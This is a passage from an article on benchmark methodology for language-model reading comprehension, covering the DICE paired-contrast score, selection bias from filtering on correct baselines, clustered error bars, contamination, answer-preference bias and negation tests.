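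This suggests that much of the disagreement came from differences in preparation. But the researchers used up to 50,000 training examples per benchmark, which is enough to teach a model a good deal as well as to reveal what it already knew. They therefore describe the result as a model's "potential" and say that direct testing is still useful for judging whether a model is ready for use.

The choice of training data can also change the result. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on 1,000 examples from each of several sources. Its accuracy on mathematics problems varied by more than 16 points depending on the source. A tester who fine-tunes a model on only one set of examples may therefore underestimate what it can do.

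Wang and Heckel's alternative needs only one example with a known answer. After training on that example, the model answers each test question repeatedly and is trained further to give its most common answer. On mathematics problems, versions of the larger, 7-billion-parameter model that others had fine-tuned for reasoning initially scored about 27 points higher on average than the original. Nearly all of this lead disappeared after every version received the new training, although models trained on a stronger system's output kept an advantage.

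Since the majority answer comes from the model itself, improvement after training on it is good evidence that the model already had part of the ability. But the method would work poorly for "almost", because the football models usually failed by repeating their baseline answer, and training on the majority answer would reinforce that mistake.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose to distinguish eliciting from teaching by how much a model has to absorb from the examples. They point out that a hidden ability and a missing one can produce the same score before training. Their measure, excess description length (EDL), adds up how much worse the model does during training than at the end:

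EDL = Σᵢ (ℓᵢ − L)

Here ℓᵢ is the model's loss on training example i just before it learns from that example, and L is the average loss of the finished model on new examples. The loss is −log₂ of the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer, so it is measured in bits and is 0 when the model is certain and right.

Suppose two models both start with a loss of 3 bits and finish at 0.2 after 100 examples. The first model's loss falls to 0.2 after one example, so its EDL is 3 − 0.2 = 2.8 bits. The second model's loss falls steadily and averages 1.6 bits, so its EDL is 100 × (1.6 − 0.2) = 140 bits. The first model probably only needed to find out what the task was, while the second had to learn how to do it.

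*Bits That Count* applies this measure to several families of models and tasks, including reading comprehension. It reports that eliciting an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a similar level, and that in many cases a few bits from a single example are enough. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* counts adjusted parameters instead. Training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning.

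For challenge sets, the measure helps with one kind of domain shift, an unfamiliar answer format. A model often learns a new format from very few examples, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself to avoid mistaking this early gain for a new ability. The measure doesn't solve the problem that Rozen and colleagues identified, because the new examples that determine L come from the same source as the training examples. The simple rule "skip sentences with 'almost'" would quickly reduce the loss on both. A low EDL could therefore mean that a model already understood "almost" or that it found an easy shortcut, and only a test like the meaning-preserving one could distinguish the two.

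Researchers can also look for a hidden ability without further training. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) examines models that complete "An animal that cannot fly is a" with "bird". Although the answer is wrong, the models usually prefer "bird" less strongly than when the sentence has no negation, so the negation affects their internal calculations. When the researchers switched off some of the attention modules, the components that pass information between words, the models largely came to prefer correct answers. The ability was present in some form, but other parts of the network were overriding it. Because no training took place, the models can't have learned a new shortcut from the test examples. However, if researchers choose which modules to switch off by checking the answers, their choice may work only for those examples.

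## Is it sound to score only the items a model already gets right?

DICE scores a model only on the items where it answers both the baseline and the control correctly. For a weak model, this leaves out most of the test. The SQuAD-trained BERT model got about 19 per cent of the baselines right, so its DICE score describes fewer than one in five of the football reports. Whether the score also represents the rest depends on why the model answered those items correctly.

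### What the score estimates

For each item, let T be 1 if the model can handle the report and the question when nothing cancels an event. Let S be 1 if the model would process the modification correctly, assuming nothing else in the item gave it trouble. If the filter passes exactly the items with T = 1, DICE estimates P(S = 1 | T = 1), the success rate on reports the model can already handle. A general claim about how well the model handles "almost" in football reports is about P(S = 1), the success rate on all the reports.

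Let t be the share of items that pass and s₀ the unknown success rate on the others. Then

P(S = 1) = t × DICE + (1 − t) × s₀

BERT's DICE score averaged 16 per cent over five versions of the test. Even if every correct baseline came with a correct control, the share of items scored, t, would be only 0.19, and those items would contribute 3 points to the rate on all items. That rate could be anywhere from 3 to 84 per cent, depending on s₀, the success rate on the excluded items. A tester has to assume something about the excluded items to get a single figure. Schlegel and colleagues assume independence, which amounts to setting s₀ equal to DICE.

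The two rates could differ in either direction. Items that pass probably have more familiar verbs and easier questions, and a model may also process "almost" better in such sentences, so DICE would be too high. But some items pass only because the model uses a shortcut, such as always naming the first player. Including these items, which the model is bound to fail, makes DICE too low.

### The selection gap

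S is unobservable on the excluded items, but the tester does know whether the model got their interventions right. Let C be 1 if an item passes the filter and A be 1 if the model answers the intervention correctly. The selection gap is the score on the items that pass minus the score on all items. Since A and C are always 0 or 1, the average of their product, E[AC], is the share of items with both, so

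P(A = 1 | C = 1) − P(A = 1) = E[AC] / E[C] − E[A]

= (E[AC] − E[A] E[C]) / E[C]

= Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1)

The covariance is positive when the model succeeds more often on items that pass. The derivation assumes nothing about why the model does so. The gap is zero if every item passes, and a given covariance produces a larger gap when fewer items pass.

Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, derived this formula and measured the gap in current models. They studied reasoning traces, the steps a model writes before its answer, rather than reading comprehension. They used arithmetic problems in which each step uses earlier results. For each problem, they made an edited version that set one intermediate value, and a program computed the new answer. C marks a correct answer to the original problem and A marks a correct answer to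 the edited one, so the filtered score has the same form as DICE without the control.

The model GLM-5.3 gave these results on 1,000 problems:

| | Edited version right | Edited version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original right | 299 | 216 | 515 |
| Original wrong | 208 | 277 | 485 |
| Total | 507 | 493 | 1,000 |

The model solved 50.7 per cent of all the edited problems (507/1,000) and 58.1 per cent of those whose originals it had solved (299/515). The gap is 7.4 points, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.3 to 10.4. The formula gives the same gap, since the covariance is 0.299 − 0.507 × 0.515 = 0.0379, and dividing it by 0.515 gives 0.074.

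Part of the gap arose because GLM-5.3 solved more of the easier originals. It solved 75 per cent of the originals with one editable operation and 92 per cent of their edited versions. With seven operations, the figures were 42 and 32 per cent. Differences in the number of operations accounted for 42.8 per cent of the gap, and Pan and Pan don't explain the rest. Three other models had gaps of 1.6, 2.4 and 6.0 points, but the smaller two could be due to chance. The gap therefore exists in practice, but these figures don't predict its size on a reading test.

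In the earlier hypothetical example, the selection gap is 5 points for Model A (20 − 15) and 35 for Model B (50 − 15). Most of Model B's gap comes from excluding reports that the model couldn't follow, which is what DICE is designed to do. A large gap shows that the score depends heavily on which items are included, but it doesn't show which of the two scores is closer to the model's ability.

### Failing the baseline and solving the intervention

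The 2024 experiment by Schlegel and colleagues has the same kind of gap. After training on SQuAD and some football reports, their RoBERTa models answered 64 per cent of the baselines and 75 per cent of the interventions correctly. Their DICE score was 94, which is 19 points higher than their accuracy on the interventions. The score uses the shorter formula, which includes an item if the model answered its baseline correctly.

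These three figures are enough to reconstruct the rest. The models got both versions right on about 0.94 × 64 = 60 per cent of items:

| Percentage of items | Intervention right | Intervention wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline right | 60 | 4 | 64 |
| Baseline wrong | 15 | 21 | 36 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

With the modification added, the models correctly answered about 41 per cent of the items whose baseline they had failed (14.8 of 36 before rounding). This percentage is approximate because each published figure is an average over three trained models and five versions of the test, and an average of ratios can differ from the ratio of the averages.

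If models failed baselines only because they couldn't handle football reports, they should fail nearly all the corresponding interventions too. The intervention score would then be about 60 per cent, not 75. The difference may be partly because the two answers are in different sentences, so a model that can't interpret Daniel's goal may still find Collins's. The meaning-preserving test showed that these models had also learned to skip sentences containing "almost". Skipping Daniel's sentence leaves fewer goals to compare, so the modification can make the question easier. That would also explain why the models scored higher on interventions than on baselines.

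DICE requires only that S be independent of T, meaning that the model's handling of "almost" must be unrelated to whether it can cope with the rest of the report. The table can't test this, because S is unobservable where T is 0. It does show that failing the baseline is connected with failing the intervention, since the models' success rates on the two rows are 94 and 41 per cent and would be equal if there were no connection. This is compatible with DICE's assumption, because a domain shift that made both versions hard would itself create such a connection.

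The table undermines the previous step, in which the tester treats a failed baseline as a sign of domain shift. On 41 per cent of the failed items, the model answered the harder-looking version correctly despite the unfamiliar text. Some of these answers were probably lucky, and others came from the skipping rule. In either case, a wrong baseline answer is poor evidence that the model can't cope with the report.

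### The evidence for independence

Schlegel and colleagues base the assumption on their finding that practice with 1,000 unmodified football reports left the DICE score almost unchanged (9, compared with 11). This gives the assumption some support, because more items presumably passed the filter after the practice, and DICE would have changed if the model had handled the modification much better or worse on the new ones. However, the published comparison gives no baseline scores, so the number of new items is unknown. Both scores are also near the bottom of the scale, as a program guessing names and numbers at random scores 5. A model that nearly always ignores "almost" will do so in familiar and unfamiliar reports alike, so its errors will look independent of the domain shift even if a better model's would not.

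A more direct check would keep the model fixed and compare groups of items. Suppose a model gets 60 per cent of baselines right when the question is "Who scored the last goal?" and 10 per cent when it is "Who scored the farthest goal?" If DICE is about the same for both, the assumption looks reasonable. If DICE is much higher for the easier question, the score on the excluded items is probably lower still, and DICE overstates the model's ability. The existing results could be grouped this way without rerunning any model.

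### The case for conditioning

Without the filter, most of BERT's errors on the interventions would count as failures to process "almost", even though the model also failed 80% of the baselines. Comparing intervention scores would then mostly rank models by how well their training had prepared them for match reports.

Pan and Pan recommend scoring every item whenever the correct answer to the edited version is known, as it always is for the football reports. That suits their purpose of measuring how often a model responds correctly to an edit across a whole set of problems. It would also suit a newspaper checking how often a model misreports matches, since the cause of an error wouldn't matter to its readers. But someone asking whether a model takes "almost" into account learns very little from a report the model can't follow, so that question requires some form of conditioning.

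Conditioning is safest when most items pass. The possible values of P(S = 1) span a range of 1 − t, where t is the pass rate, so the excluded items can change the answer by at most 10 points if 90 per cent of items pass, and by up to 81 points if 19 per cent pass. This is a reason to state the pass rate next to every DICE score, and to claim nothing about items in general when that rate is low.

### Different items for different models

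Scoring only the items a model already gets right also means that different models are tested on different questions. In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave two models 500 multiple-choice questions, then six reworded versions of each question they had answered correctly. Qwen3-32B answered 399 of the original questions correctly and failed 8.1 per cent of the rewordings, while Gemma 4 31B answered 428 correctly and failed 7.2 per cent. At least 327 questions must be shared, but the others could account for a difference this small. This matters little for the study itself, which aimed to predict failures rather than rank the two models.

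DICE is mainly for comparing models, and the number of items that pass the filter differs far more between models. In the hypothetical example, Model A's score covers 400 items and Model B's covers 160. If B got only the simplest reports right, that could explain part of its 30-point lead. Pan and Pan constructed a case in which the filter reverses a ranking. One simulated model scores 45.0 per cent on all items and another scores 70.0, but when each is scored only on the items it gets right in the original, they score 50.4 and 30.8. The reversal needs rather special conditions, including heavy use of shortcuts by the weaker model, and Pan and Pan didn't observe one in real models.

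One remedy is to compare models only on items that all of them pass. In *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether eight models keep their answers when a question's options change order, using only questions that all eight had first answered correctly. As they point out, this ensures that every model is compared on the same questions, but it doesn't make the models equal in ability or training.

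The items that all the models get right will tend to be easy, and the weakest model largely determines how many there are. For the 48 football models, there could be at most about 40 such items, the number that BiDAF passed after training on DROP. Comparing models two at a time keeps more of the test, but each comparison then uses a different set of items.

### When few items survive

The 12-point margin of error on BiDAF's score of 18 after training on DROP is only a rough guide, because Schlegel and colleagues calculate their margins as if errors were equally likely in both directions. That assumption is inaccurate for small samples with scores near 0. For 7 successes in 40, their method gives a range of about 6 to 29 per cent, while the Wilson interval, which allows for the asymmetry, gives about 9 to 32 per cent.

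A program writes the reports, so a tester can always produce more. At a score of 20 per cent, a margin of error of 3 points requires about 680 items that pass. BiDAF passed about 1 per cent, so it would need roughly 70,000 items in total. The resulting score would be precise, but it would cover only a very unusual 1 per cent of the reports.

BiDAF may also have passed those 40 items by luck. The program that picked any name or number got 6 per cent of the baselines and 8 per cent of the controls right. If its guesses were independent, it would get both right on about 20 of the 4,200 items. The program that guessed among answers of the right type got 14 and 26 per cent, so it would pass about 150, more than BiDAF did. Passing so few items is hardly evidence that a model followed the report. The intervention score on items passed by luck mostly reflects guessing, so BiDAF's score of 18 may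 have little to do with "almost".

### Items that share templates

The usual margin of error also treats each item as a separate piece of evidence. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains why this fails for reading comprehension, where several questions often concern one passage. If a model misunderstands the passage, it may get all of them wrong. To allow for this, Miller uses a clustered standard error:

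SE² = SE₀² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

SE₀ is the ordinary standard error, n is the number of questions, s̄ is the average score, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different questions i and j about the same passage. When scores on the same passage tend to be high or low together, the sum is positive and the standard error grows. For one of Anthropic's models on DROP, it roughly tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34. On RACE-H, another reading test, it grew by only 10 per cent.

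In the football test, items share sentence templates. Each report uses 6 of the 25 templates, so each template appears in about 1,000 of the 4,200 reports on average. A model that doesn't recognise one way of describing a goal may fail in many of them. This makes the scores more uncertain, by an unknown amount. If the uncertainty tripled, the difference between T5-large's scores of 29 after training on HotpotQA and 21 after training on SQuAD could be due to chance, but ALBERT-xl's score of 40 on DROP would still be clearly above ALBERT-xxl's 23.

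A tester could check for this kind of uncertainty by recalculating DICE 25 times, each time leaving out the reports whose modified sentence uses one particular template, and seeing how far the score moves. Generating the test again with the same templates can't reveal this uncertainty. Hu and colleagues take a similar precaution by keeping all the rewordings of a question together when they resample to estimate uncertainty.

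### Random variation and apparent drops

Large language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. Keeping only the items a model answered correctly on one run therefore makes its next score look like a decline, even if nothing has changed.

Suppose a model has a 90 per cent chance of answering each item in one half of a test correctly and a 30 per cent chance for each item in the other half, and that the modification has no effect on it. It gets 60 per cent of the unmodified items right. Three quarters of those come from the easier half, so its score on their modified versions is 0.75 × 90 + 0.25 × 30 = 75 per cent. A tester would conclude that the modification makes the model fail on a quarter of the items it can handle, when it causes no failures. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) reports the corresponding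 pattern in comparisons of related models, where accuracy mostly fell on questions that started high and mostly rose on those that started low.

A filtered score also leaves out questions that the model first gets wrong and then gets right. Song and colleagues reversed the order of the options in 1,700 questions for Jev 1.14, a model designed to choose among given options. It lost 113 correct answers and gained 120, so its overall accuracy rose slightly. On only the 860 questions it first answered correctly, its accuracy would appear to fall by 13 per cent. To find how many losses were due to chance, the researchers repeated the questions in their original order. Both versions of Jev lost substantially more correct answers with the order reversed than with it unchanged, so the order had a real effect on individual answers.

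Without repeated runs on the unchanged questions, a low score is hard to interpret. In *CORE*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025) counted a question as solved only if the model answered it correctly in its original order and in three others. The accuracy of Qwen2-Math-7B fell from 74.3 to 45.9 per cent, and they attribute the drop to shallow heuristics. But a model with a 74.3 per cent chance of answering any question correctly on each attempt would get all four right only about 30 per cent of the time. Some of the drop would probably have occurred even if the order had never changed.

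### Selecting on one half and measuring on the other

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, developed a remedy while studying the effect of irrelevant text. They put about 10,000 tokens of meaningless invented words before questions from four benchmarks and tested eight models. Overall accuracy usually changed little, but accuracy rose on some questions and fell on others. For example, Mistral Large 3's accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell by 3.0 points overall, but the average drop was 53.2 points, after a correction for noise, on the 10% of questions where it fell most.

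Selecting the worst tenth of questions has the same problem as selecting correct baselines, because some questions are there only through bad luck. The researchers had 20 answers to each question without the extra text and 20 with it. They randomly split each group of answers in half and calculated the change in accuracy in the first half (d₁) and the second (d₂). They selected the questions with the largest drops in the first half and used d₂ to measure the drop on those questions. Bad luck in the first half doesn't affect the second, so d₂ gives an unbiased estimate for the selected questions. They also swapped the two halves and averaged the results over 200 random splits.

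On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, GPT-5.5's score dropped 20.6 points when the same answers were used to select the items and measure the drop, and 12.0 points when separate answers were used for each. Random variation therefore produced about 40 per cent of the apparent drop. For Mistral Large 3 on GPQA, the drops were 65.3 and 61.7 points, so nearly all of the apparent drop was real.

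The same method would work for DICE. The tester asks for several answers to each baseline and control, uses half to decide which items pass, and uses the other half to measure how often the model answers the passing items correctly without the modification. In the invented example, this second baseline score would be 75 per cent, the same as the intervention score, so the apparent effect of the modification would disappear.

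Fine-tuned models like BERT give the same answer every time, so repeating a question provides no new information. But they can still get an item right because of how it happens to be worded. The football program can describe the same events in many ways, so a tester could select items using one wording and score the model on another. This would remove only the effect of chance, and the selected items would still be the ones that are easiest for the model.

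Miller recommends averaging several answers per question rather than setting the model's randomness to zero, which changes the model's behaviour and can make the overall score less precise. A question that the model gets right 60 per cent of the time may become one that it always gets right, which hides the uncertainty without removing it.

### What to report

The most useful addition to a DICE score is the number of items with each combination of results. Each item has three versions, and the model can get each version right or wrong, so there are eight combinations. The table shows invented counts that fit the earlier figures for Model B, with a likely explanation of each combination in the Daniel example.

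| Baseline | Intervention | Control | Items | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | 80 | handles the report and the modification |
| right | wrong | right | 80 | fails on the modification |
| right | right | wrong | 12 | lucky answer on the intervention |
| right | wrong | wrong | 228 | can't find the second scorer |
| wrong | right | right | 50 | can't read Daniel's sentence, or always names Collins |
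| wrong | wrong | right | 100 | distracted by Daniel's sentence |
| wrong | right | wrong | 8 | lucky answer on the intervention |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | 442 | can't cope with the report |

DICE uses only the top two rows. From all eight, a reader can calculate accuracy on each version, the pass rate (16 per cent), consistency, both versions of DICE (50 and 23 per cent) and the selection gap (35 points).

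Separate averages can't replace these counts. The BERT model trained on football reports got 81 per cent of the baselines, 79 per cent of the interventions and 76 per cent of the controls right, with a DICE score of 98. Its selection gap is also 19 points. But its pass rate could be anywhere from 57 to 76 per cent, depending on how much the correct baselines and controls overlap. On the items that didn't pass, it might have solved anywhere from about a fifth to more than half of the interventions.

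Both the all-item score and the filtered score belong in the results, each with its number of items. To compare two models, a tester should add their scores on the items that both pass and use a paired test. Schlegel and colleagues used Fisher's exact test, which treats the two models' items as separate samples. Miller recommends working with the difference d between the two models' scores on each item, whose average has the standard error

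SE = √(Var(d) / n)

Suppose two models pass the same 300 items. Both get 50 of the interventions right, the first alone gets another 40, and the second alone gets another 20. Their scores are 30 and 23.3 per cent, a difference of 6.7 points. Treating the results as separate samples gives a 95 per cent interval of −0.4 to 13.7, so the models might be equally good. The paired interval is 1.7 to 11.7, which makes a real difference likely. Pairing helps because models tend to find the same items hard, and this cancels out in the item-by-item differences.

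If items share passages or templates, the paired calculation needs the same adjustment for clustering as a single score. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the approach to more than two models, with a term for each passage's difficulty that is shared by all models. It assumes that questions about the same passage are equally closely related throughout the test, and recommends comparing the results with those from Miller's method to detect cases where they aren't.

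## Do paired tests still work for models trained on most of the web?

A tester who fine-tunes BERT on SQuAD knows which questions the model was fine-tuned on, and can be confident that newly generated football reports are unfamiliar to it. Developers train large language models on much of the public web and rarely disclose the details, which makes it much harder for outsiders to tell how unfamiliar a passage is, or whether the model was trained on the test itself. Testers also give these models instructions in a prompt instead of fine-tuning them. Finally, the models have learned many facts, which an edited passage may contradict.

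Part of the method survives these changes. A correct baseline is evidence that a model can handle this kind of text and question, whatever it trained on, so the tester doesn't need the training data to make the comparison. But some of the new problems affect the baseline itself:

| Complication | What a correct baseline makes unlikely | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed training data | The text is too unfamiliar for the model to follow | The edited version may be less familiar than the original |
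| Test items in the training data | Nothing | The model may have remembered the answer |
| Prompts instead of fine-tuning | The model can't follow the instructions or the answer format | The model may favour one answer, such as "yes" |
| Stored knowledge | Nothing | The model may have answered without using the passage |

### Familiar originals and unfamiliar edits

A contrast set keeps the domain constant because both versions of an item resemble the dataset the model trained on. For a large language model, however, the two versions may differ in familiarity. The original passage often comes from Wikipedia, which is standard training material, while the edited version may exist only in the test. Wu and colleagues found that models were less accurate on passages unlike the training text, even when told to reason step by step. But inserting a single word, such as "almost", leaves a passage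 nearly as close to the training text as before, so lost familiarity probably explains little of a model's failure on such an edit.

Larger edits can lower scores even when they leave the correct answer unchanged. In their other 2025 study, Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 234 SQuAD questions whose passages Wikipedia editors had revised. They chose revisions that had misled older models such as BERT. GPT-4o answered 93.2 per cent correctly with the original passages and 85.9 per cent with the revised ones, a net loss of 17 questions. Faulty questions could account for all of that loss. In a related sample of revisions that had misled the older models, people could still find the right answer in only 86 per cent of cases. At that rate, about 33 of the 234 questions would be faulty.

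Thirteen open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters lost an average of 4.7 per cent of their score on revised HotpotQA passages and 22.2 per cent on revised DROP passages. The DROP figure is harder to interpret because the revisions may have made some reference answers wrong. The researchers kept a question if its reference answers still appeared somewhere in the revised passage, which is a reasonable check when the question asks for a stated fact. But if an editor corrects the length of a touchdown, the answer to who scored the longest one can change even though both players' names are still in the passage.

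### Remembered test items

When test items are in a model's training data (contamination), the model can answer from memory. The effect on a paired score depends on which versions the model has memorized. If it has memorized only the original passage and its answer, it gets the baseline right without reading and may repeat that answer on the intervention, which makes its score too low. If it has memorized every version, it gets them all right, and its score is too high. Keeping only items with a correct baseline makes the underestimate worse, because memorized items are more likely to be kept.

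Researchers can check for contamination when the training data is public. Wu and colleagues searched their models' training data for exact copies of the edited passages and found between 0.2 and 8.7 per cent of them, depending on the model and dataset. An exact search misses any copy with a changed word. GPT-4o's training data isn't public, and Wu and colleagues list possible contamination as a limitation of the study that includes GPT-4o.

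A program that writes its own passages protects better, since a tester can generate reports with new players just before the test, but the sentence templates would stay the same. A language model trained on the published reports could have learned to skip sentences containing "almost", as the inoculated models did, although a few thousand reports would be a tiny part of its training text. Changing the player names wouldn't reveal this, but a tester could detect it by including a goal scored "from almost 25 metres", which such a model would wrongly skip.

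### Instructions and favourite answers

BERT learned SQuAD's answer format from tens of thousands of examples. A large language model usually gets the format from a prompt, and the prompt's wording can affect its answers. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that models frequently answer a question correctly but fail a paraphrase of it, and often do the reverse. A paired test uses the same prompt wording for every version of an item, which makes comparisons within an item fair. But the wording still affects which items pass the filter, so a tester should repeat the test with several prompts.

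A preference for one answer is a more serious problem, because it can help on one version and hurt on the other. Suppose the question is "Did Naomi Daniel score?", and the correct answer is "yes" for the baseline and "no" for the intervention. A model that always answers "yes" passes every baseline and fails every intervention. It would appear to ignore "almost", even though it hasn't used the report.

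Such preferences are common. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, tested 29 models, most of them open, on 14,320 generated prompts with words such as "probably", "might" and "must". In a typical prompt, someone is probably going to be at a party, and the question is whether it is true that the person might be there. In another version, the question is whether this is false, which reverses the correct answer. The researchers calculated each model's accuracy separately on items where "yes" is correct and items where "no" is correct, and reported the lower figure, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 0. Only 9 of the 29 did better than random guessing.

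Hasan and colleagues also found that accuracy could differ by up to 64 points depending on whether a question used a word like "incorrect" or the phrase "not correct". They note that some of this difference may be due to English usage, since "Is it not correct that...?" can sound like an invitation to agree.

Extractive questions mostly avoid the problem because no single answer fits many passages. In a yes/no test, the tester can make "no" the correct answer for half of the baselines and score the two halves separately.

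### When the passage contradicts what the model knows

*Accept or Repair* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries with Wikipedia passages. It also tested them on a counterfactual version, in which another name, date or similar item replaces the answer in the passage, so that the passage contradicts the facts. The models averaged 76.0 F1 on the original passages and 56.9 on the altered ones. Four of the six were Qwen3 models, run with their reasoning mode off.

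Some of the 19-point drop came from models giving remembered answers instead of ones they could have found in the passage. The researchers' own method keeps a model's first answer if it appears in the passage. If it doesn't, the model answers again, up to twice, with its word probabilities adjusted to give the passage more weight. Without further training, this raised the average to 65.2 on altered passages and 78.2 on the originals, so a 13-point gap remained. The method does part of the task for the model by rejecting answers that aren't in the text, and replacing a name can make a passage inconsistent, so the results don't show exactly how much of the gap is due to memory.

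A paired test is hard to interpret when a model can answer from memory, because it can pass the baseline without using the passage. If it repeats that answer after the edit, the error looks like the football models' most common one. Those models apparently failed to account for the modification, but a model asked about a real event may not have used the passage at all. The filter makes this problem worse, because questions the model can answer from memory are especially likely to pass it.

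Invented passages avoid this conflict because a model can't have a stored answer about a match that never took place. In *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge*, Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2024) compared invented statements with statements that agree or conflict with what models learned in training. The table gives examples for the questions "What is Bigos?", which is a real stew, and "What is Zorg?", which is made up.

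| | Agrees with stored knowledge | Invented | Contradicts stored knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | Bigos is a stew | Zorg is a stew | Bigos is a cake |
| Modified statement | Bigos could have been a stew | Zorg could have been a stew | Bigos could have been a cake |

The researchers started with 50 questions that ChatGPT could answer from memory. They took plain statements that answer these questions and modified them in five ways, including simple negation, "it is unlikely that" and "if" clauses. The modified statements don't answer the questions, so the model should decline to answer.

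All the models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mixtral) were almost perfect on plain invented statements. On plain statements that contradicted their knowledge, GPT-3.5 scored below 70 F1, as did GPT-4 with one of two prompts. Llama 2, Mixtral and GPT-4 with the other prompt were barely affected, so they seemed to follow the text regardless of their prior knowledge.

All the models did much worse when statements contained modal verbs or "if" clauses, even when the statements were invented. They did worst when the statement agreed with what they had learned in training. A model that has learned that bigos is a stew tends to answer "a stew" even when the text says only that it could have been one. Most models did best when the statement contradicted what they had learned, but often only because the contradiction made them decline to answer, which happened to be correct.

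These models date from 2023 and each condition had only 50 short items, so the study's main value today is its design. To apply it to a paired test, let D be the model's baseline score minus its intervention score. On invented passages, D measures the cost of the modification. On passages that agree with the model's knowledge, D also includes the pull of the remembered answer, so

effect of stored knowledge = D(familiar) − D(invented)

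Suppose modifying the text lowers a model's score from 95 to 80 on invented passages and from 98 to 60 on familiar ones. Of the 38-point drop on familiar passages, the modification itself accounts for 15 points and stored knowledge for the other 23.

This calculation requires two sets of passages that differ only in how much of their content the model has already learned. *SynthWorlds* (2025) builds such parallel sets and reports performance gaps that persist even when models are given the relevant pages. Invented material may therefore be inherently harder, so each set needs its own baseline.

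### Repeating "Madrid"

For the October 2026 study of negated questions mentioned earlier, Yoon and colleagues built 105,048 pairs from six existing sources, negating questions with "not", "n't", "never" and "by no means", and kept about half for the final test. Models repeated their original answer in 37 to 71 per cent of the pairs that passed their filter, depending on the model. For example, they answered "Madrid" to "What is not the capital of Spain?"

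The table shows how often the two commercial models changed their answer, as a percentage of the pairs scored.

| Source | What comes with the question | Share of all pairs | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Nothing | 36% | 55.3 | 66.3 |
| RippleEdits | Nothing | 13% | 43.6 | 51.0 |
| PhantomWiki | Documents about invented people | 5% | 39.1 | 67.0 |
| SynthWorlds | Documents with invented names | 1% | 31.6 | 34.9 |
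| GQA | An image | 15% | 61.4 | 73.7 |
| PTR | An image | 30% | 57.1 | 68.6 |
| Average of the six | | | 48.0 | 60.3 |

Only about 6 per cent of the pairs include a text to read, so the test mainly measures recall and image understanding. The pairs with documents are still informative because the people in them are invented. When GPT-5.6 Luna names the same man as the father-in-law and as someone who is not the father-in-law, it can't be recalling a fact from its training data. It contradicted itself in this way more often with documents than with any other material. The SynthWorlds figures are less certain, because SynthWorlds supplied only about 400 test pairs and a pair counted only if the model answered the original correctly.

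A changed answer isn't necessarily correct. If someone was both a painter and a poet, a model that answers "painter" to the original question and "poet" to the negated one has changed its answer but is wrong both times. Yoon and colleagues checked whether the new answer was of the right kind, such as a city in place of a city, but not whether it was true. It was of the right kind in 87 to 98 per cent of cases. A language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, judged whether two answers meant the same thing, and it agreed with the human majority 98 per cent of the time in a sample of another model's answers.

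People also rarely ask questions like "Who is not the father-in-law of Vita Herrera?", so a model might take the "not" for a mistake and answer the question it thinks the user meant. Yoon and colleagues give no human scores, so it's unclear how often people would do the same.

They also don't report whether GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 could reason before answering. For four of the open models, they analysed the calculations at the last word of the prompt, assuming the answer starts right after it. A model that first wrote out what the question required might account for the negation more often. In the older study by Basmov and colleagues, asking for step-by-step reasoning helped some models and made others worse.

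Models repeated their original answer more often when they were more confident in it. Scoring only originally correct items may therefore over-represent the questions on which models are most likely to fail. Models also tended to give particular answers to negated questions. For example, a model that tends to answer "Paris" when asked for something that is not the capital of a given country will be right about Spain and wrong about France. Models were especially likely to repeat an original answer when it was also one they tended to give to negated questions.

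Yoon and colleagues then trained one of the models, Gemma 3 12B, to change its answers, using only PopQA questions. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the rate of changed answers on PopQA from 58 to 97 per cent. But the model had mostly learned stock replies, giving the same answer within each category about 92 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent before. A second training method also raised the rate to about 97 per cent while keeping the answers varied, and it raised the rate on the five other sources from 47 to 85 per cent. Those sources include images and documents, so this is better evidence of a general improvement, although a changed answer could still be false.

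### Negation in passages

CONDAQA tests negation in real Wikipedia passages, each in the four versions described earlier. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (Tan and Blanco, September 2026) reports new results on it for BERT and RoBERTa, which were fine-tuned on CONDAQA's training questions, and for Llama models, which were given only instructions. The table also includes two comparisons from 2022, an early OpenAI model (text-davinci-002) and a program that always gives the most common answer.

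| Model | Accuracy | All four versions correct | Original and paraphrase correct | Original and changed negation correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 47.8 | 1.4 | – | – |
| BERT-large | 46.8 | 2.2 | 44.9 | 16.0 |
| RoBERTa-large | 54.1 | 12.7 | 51.4 | 26.8 |
| RoBERTa-large with extra training | 68.0 | 33.4 | 66.0 | 46.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 48.6 | 2.1 | 52.3 | 17.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 58.9 | 14.8 | 62.5 | 30.1 |
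| text-davinci-002 | 54.0 | 16.3 | 55.5 | 29.9 |

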